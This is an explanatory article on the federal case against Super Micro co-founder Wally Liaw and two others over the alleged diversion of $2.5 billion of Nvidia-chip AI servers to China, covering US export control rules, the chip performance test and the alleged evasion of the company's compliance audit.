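# The $2.5 billion Super Micro server case: AI chips, export controls and China

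## The case in outline, the export rules and the chips

United States v. Liaw (No. 26 Cr. 100) is a federal criminal case in Manhattan about servers containing restricted Nvidia AI chips that allegedly ended up in China. An AI chip, or GPU, is a processor that does many calculations in parallel, which suits it to training and running AI models. An AI server is a computer built around several of these chips, commonly eight, and sold as one unit. On March 19, 2026, prosecutors unsealed an indictment against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a Southeast Asian firm identified only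 as Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 at the three men's direction. Prosecutors allege that the servers, many of them assembled in the United States, often went first to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1 in Southeast Asia, and then to China in unmarked boxes. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported that Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on October 8, 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026) reported that Liaw's trial, originally due in November 2026, should now begin in March 2027. Super Micro is not a defendant.

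American manufacturers routinely sell AI servers abroad, but some sales require an export licence, which is permission from the US Commerce Department to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer. The US Department of Justice says that neither the defendants nor Super Micro ever held one for sending these servers to China. Whether they needed one depends on rules that the US government has rewritten several times since 2022, including twice in the year of the indictment.

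### Why the United States restricts AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, issued the first of the restrictions on October 7, 2022. BIS gave its reasons in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). China had announced that it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030 and was building supercomputers of the largest class. BIS wrote that the Chinese military was using such systems to speed up its decisions, planning and logistics, to improve autonomous systems for radar, jamming and electronic warfare, and to refine the calculations behind nuclear and hypersonic weapons. It also cited the use of AI to track and surveil Chinese citizens.

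A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) argued that AI models trained on advanced chips can improve the design and use of weapons, and that China wanted the chips in order to overtake the armed forces of the United States and its allies.

The 2022 controls depend on the product and its destination, regardless of how the buyer intends to use it. Older controls on American involvement in foreign weapons programmes generally applied only when the American party knew that its work served a prohibited use. BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made such uses hard to tell apart from ordinary commerce. BIS was discussing American help for Chinese chip factories, but the argument applies equally well to the chip controls. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case do not have to show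 that any server reached the Chinese military, because even a server bound for an online shopping company in Shanghai needed a licence.

Industry objected from the start. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) received 43 responses to its 2022 rule. One commenter warned that only a small group of specialists could understand it, and that smaller firms would either break it unknowingly or give up lawful trade out of caution. A member of Congress passed on a constituent's fear that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American products. BIS accepted that controls imposed by one country alone can put that country's firms at a disadvantage, and it simplified the calculations. It rejected long notice periods because six months' warning would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile. The worry about foreign suppliers has persisted and is behind much of the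 policy reversal of 2025 and 2026. The complaint about complexity has less bearing on this case, because prosecutors allege forged paperwork and fake servers, which don't look much like the result of misreading the regulations.

### How the licence requirement works

An exporter first classifies the item against the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of controlled goods. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090. The exporter then checks the destination and the end user, which is the party that will operate the equipment, not the one that orders it. If the chip meets the performance test in the entry and the destination is China (including Hong Kong), the exporter must apply for a licence before shipping. From October 2022 BIS reviewed most such applications under a "presumption of denial", meaning it refused them unless the applicant could show good reason for an exception.

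Putting the chip inside a computer does not avoid the requirement. In 2022 BIS created a companion entry, 4A090, for computers, assemblies and components that contain a 3A090 chip. An AI chip has to be mounted on a board with power, cooling and network connections before it can be used, so a control that covered only bare chips would stop applying once a manufacturer installed the chip in a server. Some servers fall under other entries on the control list because of features such as encryption, so in 2023 BIS added matching paragraphs to nine more entries. A Super Micro server holding eight H100s therefore needed a licence for China, as the chips alone did.

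The requirement also covers re-export, which means sending a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another, and transfers from one party to another inside China. A server that leaves California for Taiwan is still under US rules when a freight company in Southeast Asia loads it onto a ship for Shenzhen. BIS also extended the requirement to certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software. This matters for a company like Nvidia, which designs its chips in the United States and has them manufactured largely in Taiwan.

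In October 2023 BIS extended its licence requirement, which had covered China and Macau, to several dozen countries, but it left out most of Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. In 2024 and 2025 an exporter could generally send an AI server to a genuine local customer there without a licence. A January 2025 rule on worldwide chip exports did not change this, because BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. From November 17, 2023, however, the exporter needed a licence if the customer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China, wherever the customer's own premises were.

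The lawfulness of a sale to Southeast Asia could depend almost entirely on who the end user was. Prosecutors allege diversion, which means sending a controlled item to a destination or user other than the one declared. They say the defendants and executives of Company-1 prepared false records showing Company-1 as the end user, while the real customers were in China. By their account, the records described a sale that Super Micro's compliance staff could approve, when the staff could not have approved sending the servers to their actual destination.

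### The performance test, worked for one chip

BIS does not control AI chips by brand name. It sets a threshold for a quantity called total processing performance, or TPP, and the definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

"MacTOPS" is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can in theory perform each second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total (D = A × B + C). Most of the computation in a neural network consists of this step. The industry counts it as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. Bit length is the size in bits of the numbers being multiplied. The formula therefore amounts to multiplying the speed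 on the manufacturer's data sheet, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits.

BIS multiplies a chip's speed by bit length because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers will often perform 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers, so without the correction it would look twice as powerful at 8 bits as at 16. BIS uses these figures as its example, in which 300 × 16 and 600 × 8 both equal 4,800. If the results differ, the highest one counts.

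A TPP of 4,800 is also the threshold. Any chip at or above it falls under the strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a. Nvidia rates the fastest version of its H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so:

989 × 16 = 15,824

That is roughly 3.3 times the threshold. The 8-bit figure, about 1,979 trillion operations per second, gives almost the same answer.

Nvidia's data sheet also lists a 16-bit speed of about 1,979 trillion operations per second for the H100, but that figure applies only to "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips numbers known to be zero. BIS counts only the "dense" figure, with nothing skipped. Using the sparse figure by mistake would double the H100's score to nearly 32,000. This would not have mattered in 2024, when the chip was far above the threshold either way, but it matters more under the 2026 rules, which also have an upper limit.

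A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 also falls under 3A090.a if it has at least 5.92 TPP points per square millimetre of silicon. Without this second test, a designer could split one powerful chip into several weaker ones and sell them as a set.

### The H100, H200 and B200

Prosecutors name three Nvidia chip models in the indictment. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* describes them as the leading processors for training cutting-edge large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding tools. Developers train these language models on thousands of linked chips, often for months, and then use many more chips to answer users' requests.

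The H100 went on sale in 2022 and became the standard chip of the AI boom that followed ChatGPT. The H200 pairs essentially the same processor with more memory (141 gigabytes against the H100's 80) and a faster connection to that memory. Its TPP is therefore no higher, but it runs large models noticeably better, because a chip producing text must reread much of the model's stored numbers for every word or part of a word. The B200 belongs to Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell. It joins two pieces of silicon in one package, and both count towards its TPP because BIS adds up all the processing units on a chip. The figures below are approximate and based on Nvidia's published specifications.

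| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (dense) | TPP | Memory speed per second | Exports to China, 2024–2025 | Exports from the US to China after January 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,800 | 3.4 terabytes | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case-by-case review |
| H200 | 989 trillion | 15,800 | 4.8 terabytes | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, case-by-case review |
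| B200 | 2,250 trillion | 36,000 | 8 terabytes | Licence, presumption of denial | Licence, presumption of denial |

All three models were well above the threshold throughout the period of the alleged sales. Even the slowest performed at more than three times the threshold.

All three were about the best chips available in 2024 and 2025, but by late 2026 Nvidia had moved on to a newer generation called Vera Rubin.

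### What changed in 2026

The government first loosened the export rules just after the alleged sales. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that it would allow sales of the H200, and of a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, to China in return for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put the policy into regulation on January 15, 2026, in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 is under both limits, and the B200 is under neither.

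An applicant had to meet strict conditions. It had to certify that American customers would not wait longer for their own orders, and that shipments of the chip to China would not exceed half of what it had sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory had to test samples before they left the country. The Chinese recipient had to screen its customers, and the applicant had to list any remote users from China, Russia and a few other countries. The change applied only to exports from the United States. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports to China from anywhere else.

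Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress on July 14 that H200 exports to China had so far been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). This was partly because the Chinese government required its own import licences and had a domestic chip industry to protect. A limited number of the chips reached the internet companies ByteDance and Tencent only in August, as James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. On November 17, Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling the H200 in China. China had already been refusing most deliveries, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

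Meanwhile, on May 31, 2026, BIS published its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which confirmed that exporters need a licence to sell advanced chips to a firm with a Chinese parent even if the firm operates outside China, for example in Malaysia. A BIS spokesperson told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023, so John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, was generous in praising the administration for closing a "loophole" two days after the guidance came out (House China Select Committee, *Moolenaar*, 2026). According to the guidance, exporters had become unsure whether the requirement still applied because BIS had moved it into the worldwide rule of January 2025 and then announced that it would not enforce that rule. BIS confirmed that the older requirement remained in force. For the Super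 Micro case, this means that selling to a Chinese-owned company in Southeast Asia already required a licence when Company-1 was placing its orders.

Until the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened the rules in November 2026, they dealt mainly with where chips physically were, and a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre over the internet. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese AI model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, and quotes an export lawyer who thinks the training may have happened in data centres outside China. If so, smuggling is not the only explanation for such models. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau presented its new rule as a way to stop buyers from using remote access to get round the controls.

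The rule took effect on November 19. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. They also need one for any shipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS chose because of the risk of diversion, unless the customer is a qualifying American-owned company. If that requirement had existed in 2024, a buyer in one of the listed Southeast Asian countries would have had to go through a licence review before receiving any servers. At the end of 2026, the rules for sales to much of Southeast Asia are stricter than they were during the alleged scheme. The rules for exporting H200-class chips directly to China are somewhat looser on paper, but Nvidia no longer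 makes such exports.

### Why later permission does not excuse earlier exports

An obvious argument for the defence is that sending H200s to China in 2025 cannot have been very grave if the government was prepared to let Nvidia sell them there in January 2026. The day after the indictment became public, the Washington Times (2026) suggested that the shifts in policy might make the case difficult to prosecute.

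The point is legally weak. The January 2026 rule changed how BIS reviews applications, but exporters still needed a licence. Shipping an H200 to China without applying would have broken the rules in February 2026 just as in February 2025. Prosecutors say that nobody in this case held a licence at any time, so the more favourable review policy did not apply.

Even a full repeal would probably not have helped. In United States v. Hark (1944), the Supreme Court held that the government could prosecute people for violating a wartime price regulation even after revoking it, because the offence took place while the regulation was in force and the statute behind it still stood. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the chip controls, is also still in force.

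The alleged shipments would also be unlikely to qualify under the newer policy. B200s exceed its limits. Servers already in Taiwan or Southeast Asia would travel to China as re-exports, which still face a presumption of denial. Applicants must also tell BIS who will receive the chips, information that prosecutors accuse the defendants of hiding.

The change of policy might matter in arguments about harm. In its announcement, the Justice Department described the transfer of such hardware to China as an unacceptable risk to national security, two months after another part of the government had agreed to consider licensing some of it. A defence lawyer could point out that contrast to a jury, or to a judge at sentencing. The argument would be stronger for the H100s and H200s than for the B200s, so the mix of chips in the diverted servers may affect the strength of the defence's case as well as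 the servers' price.

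## Super Micro, the three men and the purchasing chain, to the end of 2024

Super Micro Computer, also written Supermicro, designs and builds servers and data storage systems in San Jose, California. Charles Liang, his wife Sara Liu and Wally Liaw founded the company in 1993, and Liang still runs it as chairman and chief executive. The company buys AI chips from other companies, mainly Nvidia, builds them into servers and sells the servers to cloud companies and other businesses with data centres. *Supermicro’s cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) credits Liang with helping Elon Musk to build Colossus, a large AI computing cluster, in 122 days.

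### Dependence on Nvidia

City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System, a Florida pension fund, is suing Super Micro over the fall in its shares. The fund's *Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* (2026) says that servers with Nvidia chips bring in the "vast majority" of the company's revenue. A later summary by the fund's lawyers, BLB&G's *City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System v. Super Micro Computer, Inc* (2026), says only "a significant part". Nvidia relies less on Super Micro, which accounts for roughly 9% of Nvidia's revenue, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper.

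The pension fund also describes a "first-to-market" partnership with Nvidia that lets Super Micro ship servers with the newest chips before longer-established competitors do. That would have made Super Micro attractive to anyone who wanted B200s early, including buyers in China.

Supermicro's revenue rose 110% to $14.9 billion in the fiscal year that ended in June 2024, and Liang credited record demand for AI infrastructure. But its margins were thin. In the last quarter of that fiscal year, its gross margin excluding stock-based pay was 11.3%, so about 11 cents of each dollar of sales remained after the cost of parts and assembly. A company with such margins increases its profit mostly by selling more, so a single customer that repeatedly places large orders is valuable to it.

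Super Micro also manufactures in Taiwan, at a site in the Taoyuan area shared with two suppliers, Ablecom and Compuware. Liang's younger brothers run both suppliers, and Super Micro paid them about $983 million over three fiscal years, according to Gerut. A sibling of Liaw's owns 11.7% of Ablecom and 8.7% of Compuware. Investors and regulators have long questioned these family ties, but the indictment does not name either supplier.

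### The Iran case and the accounting case

Super Micro had broken export law before. Between September 2001 and March 2003 it sent servers, motherboards and computer cases to Iran six times, through a distributor in Dubai and without the licences that the US embargo required. The company pleaded guilty in 2006 and paid a $150,000 fine, according to court records cited in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026). It paid a further $125,400 to BIS and $179,327 to the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, for a total of about $455,000. Some of the BIS charges were for stating on export declarations that the company needed no licence. BIS also wrote that Super Micro's senior director of strategic sales knew or had reason to know about the embargo.

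Gerut sees the same pattern in the China case, in which a seller finds a nearby country where the sale is legal, hides the real buyer and lets the goods travel on. The comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence against Liaw, because the government did not charge or name any of the three founders over Iran, and sending goods through a third country is a common way around any embargo. The government also sees the company quite differently this time. Super Micro was the offender in 2006, but in 2026 prosecutors say the defendants deceived its compliance staff.

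The Iran case led Super Micro to set up an in-house export control programme while the government was still investigating. By 2024 the company had a compliance team that could audit customers and stop shipments. Any scheme like the one prosecutors describe would have had to get past that team.

The company's next serious trouble was over its accounts. Nasdaq suspended trading in the shares in 2018 because Super Micro had not filed its financial reports on time, and delisted them in March 2019. The shares returned to the exchange in 2020. That year the company paid $17.5 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. The SEC found that Super Micro had recorded revenue too early, including on goods sent to warehouses but not yet delivered to customers. Howard Hideshima, the former chief financial officer who had also signed the Iran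 settlements, paid $50,000. Neither he nor the company admitted or denied the findings. The case forms the background to Liaw's first departure, though it did not involve exports.

### Liaw, Chang and Sun

Liaw, a US citizen from Fremont, California, was 71 when federal agents arrested him. He had run Super Micro's international sales until January 2018, when he resigned all his positions after an investigation by the board's audit committee. He returned as an adviser on business development in May 2021, became a full-time senior executive in August 2022, and rejoined the board in December 2023. When he was arrested, he held about 2.6% of the company. The Stack's *Super Micro exec arrested for inappropriate hairdryer use* valued his shares at $464 million.

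Prosecutors say the alleged scheme began in about 2024, when Liaw had just returned to the board. His job as senior vice president of business development gave him good reason to deal with a fast-growing customer, but as a director he also shared responsibility for overseeing the company. City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System notes that he signed the annual report for fiscal 2024, which warned investors that breaches of sanctions law could bring criminal penalties.

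Chang, 53, is a citizen of Taiwan. Prosecutors call him a general manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office, but Supermicro's *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) calls him "a sales manager in Taiwan". This small difference matters because the more senior Chang was, the harder it is for Super Micro to present the affair as the work of a few individuals acting against its policies.

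Sun, 44, also a citizen of Taiwan, was not an employee. Prosecutors call him a "fixer" who worked with Liaw and Chang. Super Micro called him a contractor and ended its relationship with him on the day of his arrest. Sun pleaded guilty to conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government, according to AsiaOne. He has therefore admitted his own participation, but his plea does not establish what Liaw and Chang did. Most of the acts that prosecutors attribute to Sun individually date from the second half of 2025. Their account of 2024 focuses much more on Liaw, Chang and the executives of Company-1.

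### The alleged route from order to delivery

According to the U.S. Department of Justice, the chain began with brokers who had customers in China and worked closely with Liaw and Chang. It says the defendants, the brokers and Company-1's executives used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China they should go. If that is right, the participants were choosing destinations in China while Super Micro's order books showed a customer in Southeast Asia. Super Micro's compliance staff had no access to these discussions.

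Liaw and Chang then allegedly told the executives of Company-1 what to buy, and Company-1 sent Super Micro purchase orders in its own name. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation*, which quotes the indictment at length, reports that the orders served to "reserve and purchase large allocations" of servers. Nvidia's best chips were scarce in 2024, so server makers had to decide which customers would get them and when, and someone inside Super Micro had to approve Company-1's share. The purchase orders were the first documents to hide the servers' destination, because they named Company-1 but not the customers behind it.

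A purchase order alone was not enough, so the defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly added the false records and messages that presented Company-1 as the end user. A manufacturer cannot easily check such a claim from California. It would normally ask the employees who know the customer best, in this case its business development chief and its manager in Taiwan, but prosecutors say both knew the claim was false.

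Prosecutors treat the compliance team as the target of this deception, and Super Micro also presents itself as a victim. In a civil suit for damages, the City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System alleges that the company itself deliberately rerouted servers to China, but the fund relies heavily on an indictment that does not charge the company.

Once Super Micro had approved an order, it often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan. The company's records showed a delivery to a Southeast Asian customer through Taiwan, but prosecutors say that Chang, who worked in Taiwan, knew the servers would go on to China. They have not charged the staff who packed and moved the servers in Taiwan.

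The first leg of the journey may also have been the most important legally. Under US export rules, goods that pass through one country on the way to another count as exports to the final destination. If the defendants already intended a server for China when it left the United States, it was an unlicensed export to China, even if it then spent weeks in Taiwan. If they decided only later to send it to China, the offence would be an unlicensed re-export. Prosecutors can argue either, but the messages about Chinese delivery addresses support the first argument.

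Super Micro next delivered the servers from Taiwan to Company-1. Because Company-1 did briefly have the servers, a genuine delivery record could support a false end-user record. Company-1's executives allegedly knew that the company would not keep the servers.

Company-1, in consultation with the defendants, then used a shipping and logistics firm to move the servers from Super Micro's packaging into unmarked boxes. A manufacturer's name and model number on the boxes could have revealed the contents to a customs officer or a warehouse worker. The logistics firm must have known that it was swapping branded boxes for plain ones, but the Justice Department's account leaves open whether its staff knew that the contents needed a licence. The boxes then went to China. The account does not describe the customs papers for this last leg or name the buyers.

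Company-1 paid Super Micro through financial institutions in the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*. That gives prosecutors in Manhattan a connection to a sale between a Californian manufacturer and an Asian customer.

On this account, only the brokers, the three defendants and some executives of Company-1 knew the servers' true destination. Most of the people who approved, built and moved the servers could have done their jobs honestly. The central issue for Liaw is therefore what he knew. Prosecutors have to show that he joined the conspiracy wilfully, and much of what he did in public view, such as pursuing a large customer and asking for its orders to go through, was simply his job. The messages about addresses in China would be much stronger evidence than the purchase orders. In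 its announcement, the Justice Department attributes those messages to the defendants as a group, so a jury will need to know which messages Liaw himself wrote or read.

### How fast the sales grew

CRN, citing the indictment, reports that Company-1 was Super Micro's eleventh most profitable customer worldwide by the fourth quarter of fiscal 2024 (April to June 2024), with about $99.7 million in revenue for the quarter. Gerut gives the $99.7 million as a figure for the whole fiscal year, but CRN follows the indictment's wording more closely and is probably right.

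Super Micro's total revenue that quarter was $5.31 billion, according to Constellation Research's *Supermicro sees fiscal 2025 revenue of $26 billion to $30 billion*. Company-1 accounted for about 1.9% of it. Super Micro was telling investors that China brought in around 1% of its revenue. If most of the servers that Company-1 bought that quarter ended up in China, the hidden sales through this one customer were about as large as all the sales to China that Super Micro reported, and possibly larger.

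The trade was also still small compared with what came later. The alleged $2.5 billion averages a little over $310 million a quarter over two years, and trade in the quarter to June 2024 was less than a third of that.

The Justice Department says the motive was "to drive sales and generate revenues". Liaw's direct share of the profit would have been small. At the company's average margin, $99.7 million in sales leaves about $11 million in gross profit, and his 2.6% share of that is less than $300,000. He held shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars, so he would have gained much more from a rise in the share price, and investors in 2024 were watching Super Micro's growth closely. But a customer that accounted for 1.9% of revenue would not have moved the price very far by itself. The financial motive looks more convincing for the much larger orders of 2025 than for those of 2024.

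### The October 2024 audit and the false leases

A company that orders servers in large numbers also needs somewhere to put them. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts. If each one cost $300,000, a rough price for the time, Company-1's purchases in that single quarter would have come to about 330 servers. At full load they would draw more than 3 megawatts, before any cooling. A company that really used them would need its own data centre or leased space in someone else's, and more space with each new order.

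As the purchases increased, Super Micro's compliance team put compliance holds on Company-1, stopping shipments while it checked the orders. It also began an audit to establish whether Company-1 was a genuine end user with somewhere to run what it had bought. Hagens Berman (2026), a law firm that is suing Super Micro on behalf of shareholders, dates the audit to October 2024.

Hagens Berman, citing the indictment, says that Super Micro insiders kept the auditors out of the data centres where Company-1 was supposedly running the servers. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, Chang worked with Company-1's executives to control the auditors' access, and allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor to carry out the inspection. Gerut adds that this auditor was a Super Micro employee.

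Auditors who cannot enter a building have to rely on documents. Prosecutors say that Chang helped to produce false lease agreements, which made it appear that Company-1 had rented enough data-centre space for all the servers it was buying. The leases addressed the mismatch between the size of the orders and the customer's capacity, which would have worried a careful reviewer. Producing false leases was also much cheaper than renting the space. But a lease shows only that a company has room for servers, not whether the servers are there.

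The sources differ on Liaw's part in this. Hagens Berman says Liaw and another senior employee obstructed the audit. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* links both Liaw and Chang to the lifting of the holds, but mentions only Chang in connection with the auditors' access, the friendly auditor and the leases. Hagens Berman has an interest in blaming the most senior people it can, because a director's misconduct helps a shareholder suit more than a regional manager's does. If Chang never appears in court, the jury may have to decide how much Liaw knew about the leases Chang allegedly helped to forge.

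The compliance team also asked Company-1 questions about its business. According to the passages CRN quotes, the defendants used encrypted apps to exchange draft answers that contained false information about Company-1's sales and operations. This is one of the more damaging allegations, because an executive who honestly believed in the customer might help it fill in a form but would have little reason to secretly draft false answers to his own company's questions.

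Prosecutors say that the defendants finally pressured compliance staff to authorise deliveries to Company-1, knowing that the servers would go on to China, and that Liaw and Chang took steps to have the holds removed. Such pressure proves little by itself, because sales executives in most companies complain about delayed orders, and Liaw's lawyers could say that he was trying to keep an important customer happy. The allegation becomes serious when combined with the false leases and the drafted answers, if prosecutors can show that Liaw knew about them.

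Super Micro's compliance structure probably did not help. For at least part of 2024 its chief financial officer, David Weigand, was also its chief compliance officer, so the executive who reported revenue to investors was also responsible for the staff who could delay it. Prosecutors have not charged Weigand. To refuse, the compliance staff would also have had to tell a co-founder who sat on the board that they did not believe his customer.

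The audit also coincided with a crisis over the company's accounts. Ernst & Young, Super Micro's financial auditor, resigned in October 2024 because it could no longer rely on what management and the board's audit committee told it. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*, reported that the firm's concerns included at least eleven export transactions, although a company review later found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the rules. Hagens Berman presents the resignation and the obstructed compliance audit as connected, but its announcement does not say that any of the eleven transactions involved Company-1. Without that, the link is mainly one of timing. A weaker connection is still plausible, because Super Micro was at risk of losing its Nasdaq listing again and its senior managers may have had little attention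 to spare for one customer in Southeast Asia.

### Public assurances and the spot checks of December 2024

Super Micro had known for months that its servers were turning up in China. City of Hialeah Employees' Retirement System recounts that Reuters reported in April 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained restricted Nvidia chips inside servers from Super Micro and other makers. Super Micro replied that it complied with the rules and investigated whenever it learned that a third party had exported its products without a licence. A law firm acting for Super Micro told Reuters that the company went "above and beyond" what the rules required. In December 2024 the company published an export compliance policy that made every employee responsible for following US export and re-export controls.

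The people who wrote these assurances may have been sincere. If prosecutors are right, they may have been relying on records that Liaw and Chang had helped to falsify. The pension fund argues that the company misled its investors, and it can point out that Liaw was a senior executive and a director throughout the period. The Reuters report gave Super Micro a reason to look harder at large new customers in the region, and the October audit suggests that some of the company's staff were doing so.

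Late in 2024, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia to review how its chips were reaching China, and Nvidia asked its large distributors, including Super Micro, to spot-check customers in Southeast Asia. Reuters and The Information, a technology news site, reported the request on December 19. The checks were meant to confirm that customers still had the servers they had bought. Company-1 could not have passed such a check with a lease, because an inspector would want to see the machines, and prosecutors say many were already in China.

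## The rush of early 2025 and the size of the trade

A month after Nvidia asked for its spot checks in Southeast Asia, the US government adopted a rule that would have required officials to review many customers there before any server shipped. BIS announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which most people in the trade called the AI Diffusion Rule, on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule gave companies selling AI servers to Southeast Asia about four months to finish deliveries under the old terms, which let most genuine local customers buy without a licence.

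### The worldwide licence rule

The new rule imposed what Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) calls a "global licensing requirement" on advanced chips. An exporter would need a licence or a specific exemption almost wherever the buyer was.

The exemptions depended largely on the country. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, the rule exempted 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and kept China, Russia, Iran and North Korea shut out. About 120 other countries faced caps on the number of chips they could import. None of the 18 was in Southeast Asia, where most countries faced the caps.

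The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set the caps in total processing performance, the measure it also uses to decide whether to control a chip. According to its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips that BIS licensed for a country would count against that country's allocation. The owner of a data centre's chips could instead apply for approved status, which came with its own allocation. The owner would then have to satisfy BIS about its ownership, supply chain, staff and physical security, and name any other companies involved in running the site if it could not vouch for everything itself. Company-1 would have had difficulty with that application if, as prosecutors say, the leases for most of its data-centre space were false.

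Under the rule, the buyer would have had to convince government licensing officers, who would not have had sales targets or a co-founder asking them to hurry. Diversion would still have been possible, since a buyer willing to deceive Super Micro might also have been willing to deceive BIS.

Export Compliance Daily reported that Gina Raimondo, the outgoing commerce secretary, fully expected the next administration to consider changes to the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, 2025, the Trump administration's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would rescind the rule and that its enforcement officers should ignore it in the meantime (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that the text of the regulations stayed the same, because BIS had yet to publish a formal notice. In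 practice, the worldwide requirement never applied. Also on May 13, BIS issued guidance to American companies on protecting their supply chains against diversion.

### Liaw's messages and the May 13 deadline

Prosecutors say that Liaw rushed to ship servers before new restrictions took effect. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China*, recounts the messages from the indictment. In January 2025 Liaw allegedly texted an executive at Company-1, "We need to speed these up before May 13!" A few days later he wrote that Super Micro could ship all of the executive's "512 x B200" by February, and again urged him to move fast before May 13. The Biden administration issued the restrictions, though Gerut attributes them to the Trump administration.

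The date in the messages, May 13, is two days earlier than the official compliance deadline of May 15. The rule took effect on January 13, as the Federal Register (2025) records, but exporters had 120 days before they had to comply with most of it. BIS counted those days from the rule's publication on January 15. Counting from January 13 instead gives May 13, a date that also appears in the National Law Review's copy of ArentFox Schiff's alert *The Parting Blow*, although the version on the law firm's own website has May 15. Liaw was almost certainly referring to the compliance deadline, since he could not have known in January that BIS would withdraw the rule on May 13.

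The size of the order is less clear than the deadline. Gerut takes "512 x B200" to mean 512 chips, which would fill 64 eight-chip servers and cost about $26 million at the period's price of roughly $400,000 a server. But server salesmen also use a chip's name for the whole machine, so the order could also have been for 512 servers, which would hold 4,096 chips and cost about $205 million. A $26 million order would be ordinary for a customer that had spent $99.7 million in one quarter of 2024, but a $205 million order would be very large.

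The messages are also debatable evidence of Liaw's intentions. An honest seller with an honest customer in Southeast Asia would have had good reason to hurry, because the sale needed no licence before the deadline but would have needed one afterwards, with a wait and perhaps a refusal. Liaw's lawyers can argue that he was hurrying a lawful sale, as any sales executive would, and that he wrote of "your" B200s, as one would to a real buyer.

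If Liaw knew that the servers were going to China, the sales already needed a licence, so the new rule would have changed who examined the paperwork but not whether the sales were legal. Until May, only Super Micro's own staff had to believe the false records naming Company-1 as the end user. After the deadline, BIS would have had to believe them too. On the prosecutors' theory, Liaw was hurrying to make the sales while the false records were still enough.

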